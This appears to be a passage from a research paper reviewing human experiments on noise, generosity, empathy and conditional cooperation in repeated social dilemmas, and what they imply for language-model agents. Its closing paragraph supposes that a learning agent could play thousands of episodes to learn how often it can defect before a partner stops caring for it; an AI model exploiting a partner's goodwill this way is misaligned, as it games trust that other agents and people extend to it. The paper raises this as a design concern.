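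Related experiments support this explanation. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidents made people cooperate less with a partner that played tit-for-tat, and that making the partner more generous could overcome this effect. Klapwijk and Van Lange followed up in 2009 with *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, which reports two studies using a parcel delivery task. The first compared partners that always cooperated, never cooperated or played tit-for-tat. The second compared tit-for-tat with a generous partner, which returned somewhat more than it received, and a stingy one, which returned somewhat less. Accidents reduced both cooperation and trust, but less so when the partner was generous or always cooperated.

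Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity works partly by building trust. When a partner gives more than it received, its good intentions are hard to doubt, and people who trust a partner are less likely to think its next accident was deliberate. Generosity may help before an accident as well as after one. An agent that can only cooperate or defect can't show this kind of goodwill while both sides are cooperating, because it has no more generous move. LASE can give gifts of any size, but its gifts shrink as cooperation becomes expected, so a reliable partner sees less of the goodwill that might help it excuse an accident.

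*Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues, 2017) compared people playing for themselves with people representing a group. Participants played 35 rounds of a two-player game, with or without noise, in which each player decided how much to give. The representatives coped worse with noise because they had less trust in the other side's good intentions. Language-model agents usually act on someone else's behalf, so results from people playing for themselves may overestimate how well the agents would cope. This concern applies only if the agents share the representatives' distrust, which the experiment can't show.

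Sautter, Littvay and Bearnes found in *A dual-edged sword* that people with a stronger general disposition to feel empathy did not cooperate more overall in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They tended to be either highly cooperative or highly uncooperative. Two agents whose concern for each other depends on how the other behaves could produce the same split, since a small difference at the start of a game can lead to lasting cooperation or lasting defection. Other studies have found that empathy helps when an experimenter induces it for a particular person, and this difference in the kind of empathy may be enough to explain the conflicting findings.

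Payoffs also affect how people respond to a partner. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports online experiments with eight versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Few second movers returned cooperation and punished defection in all eight, and most changed strategy from one version to another, so results from one payoff table are a weak guide to behaviour in another. Second movers were more likely to be conditionally cooperative when they had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would cost the first mover more. An empathy weight predicts both effects, because the greed threshold falls when the agent gains less by defecting or its partner loses more. The researchers note that the pattern also fits a model in which people choose partly at random but make costly errors less often.

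Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, review evidence that people may favour someone they feel empathy for at the expense of the group, and that this sometimes threatens the common good more than selfishness does. Conditional concern could similarly harm a group of agents if each rewards only the partners that have helped it directly.

These experiments show that concern can survive a known defection and that generosity can limit the damage from accidents. Whether artificial agents would behave the same way depends on how their designers define and update concern. A person in a 35-round game already knows from experience that accidents happen, and has little time to find weaknesses in the other player's generosity. A learning agent may start without that knowledge, and it can play thousands of episodes against the same partner, long enough to learn how often it can defect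 before the partner loses concern for it.
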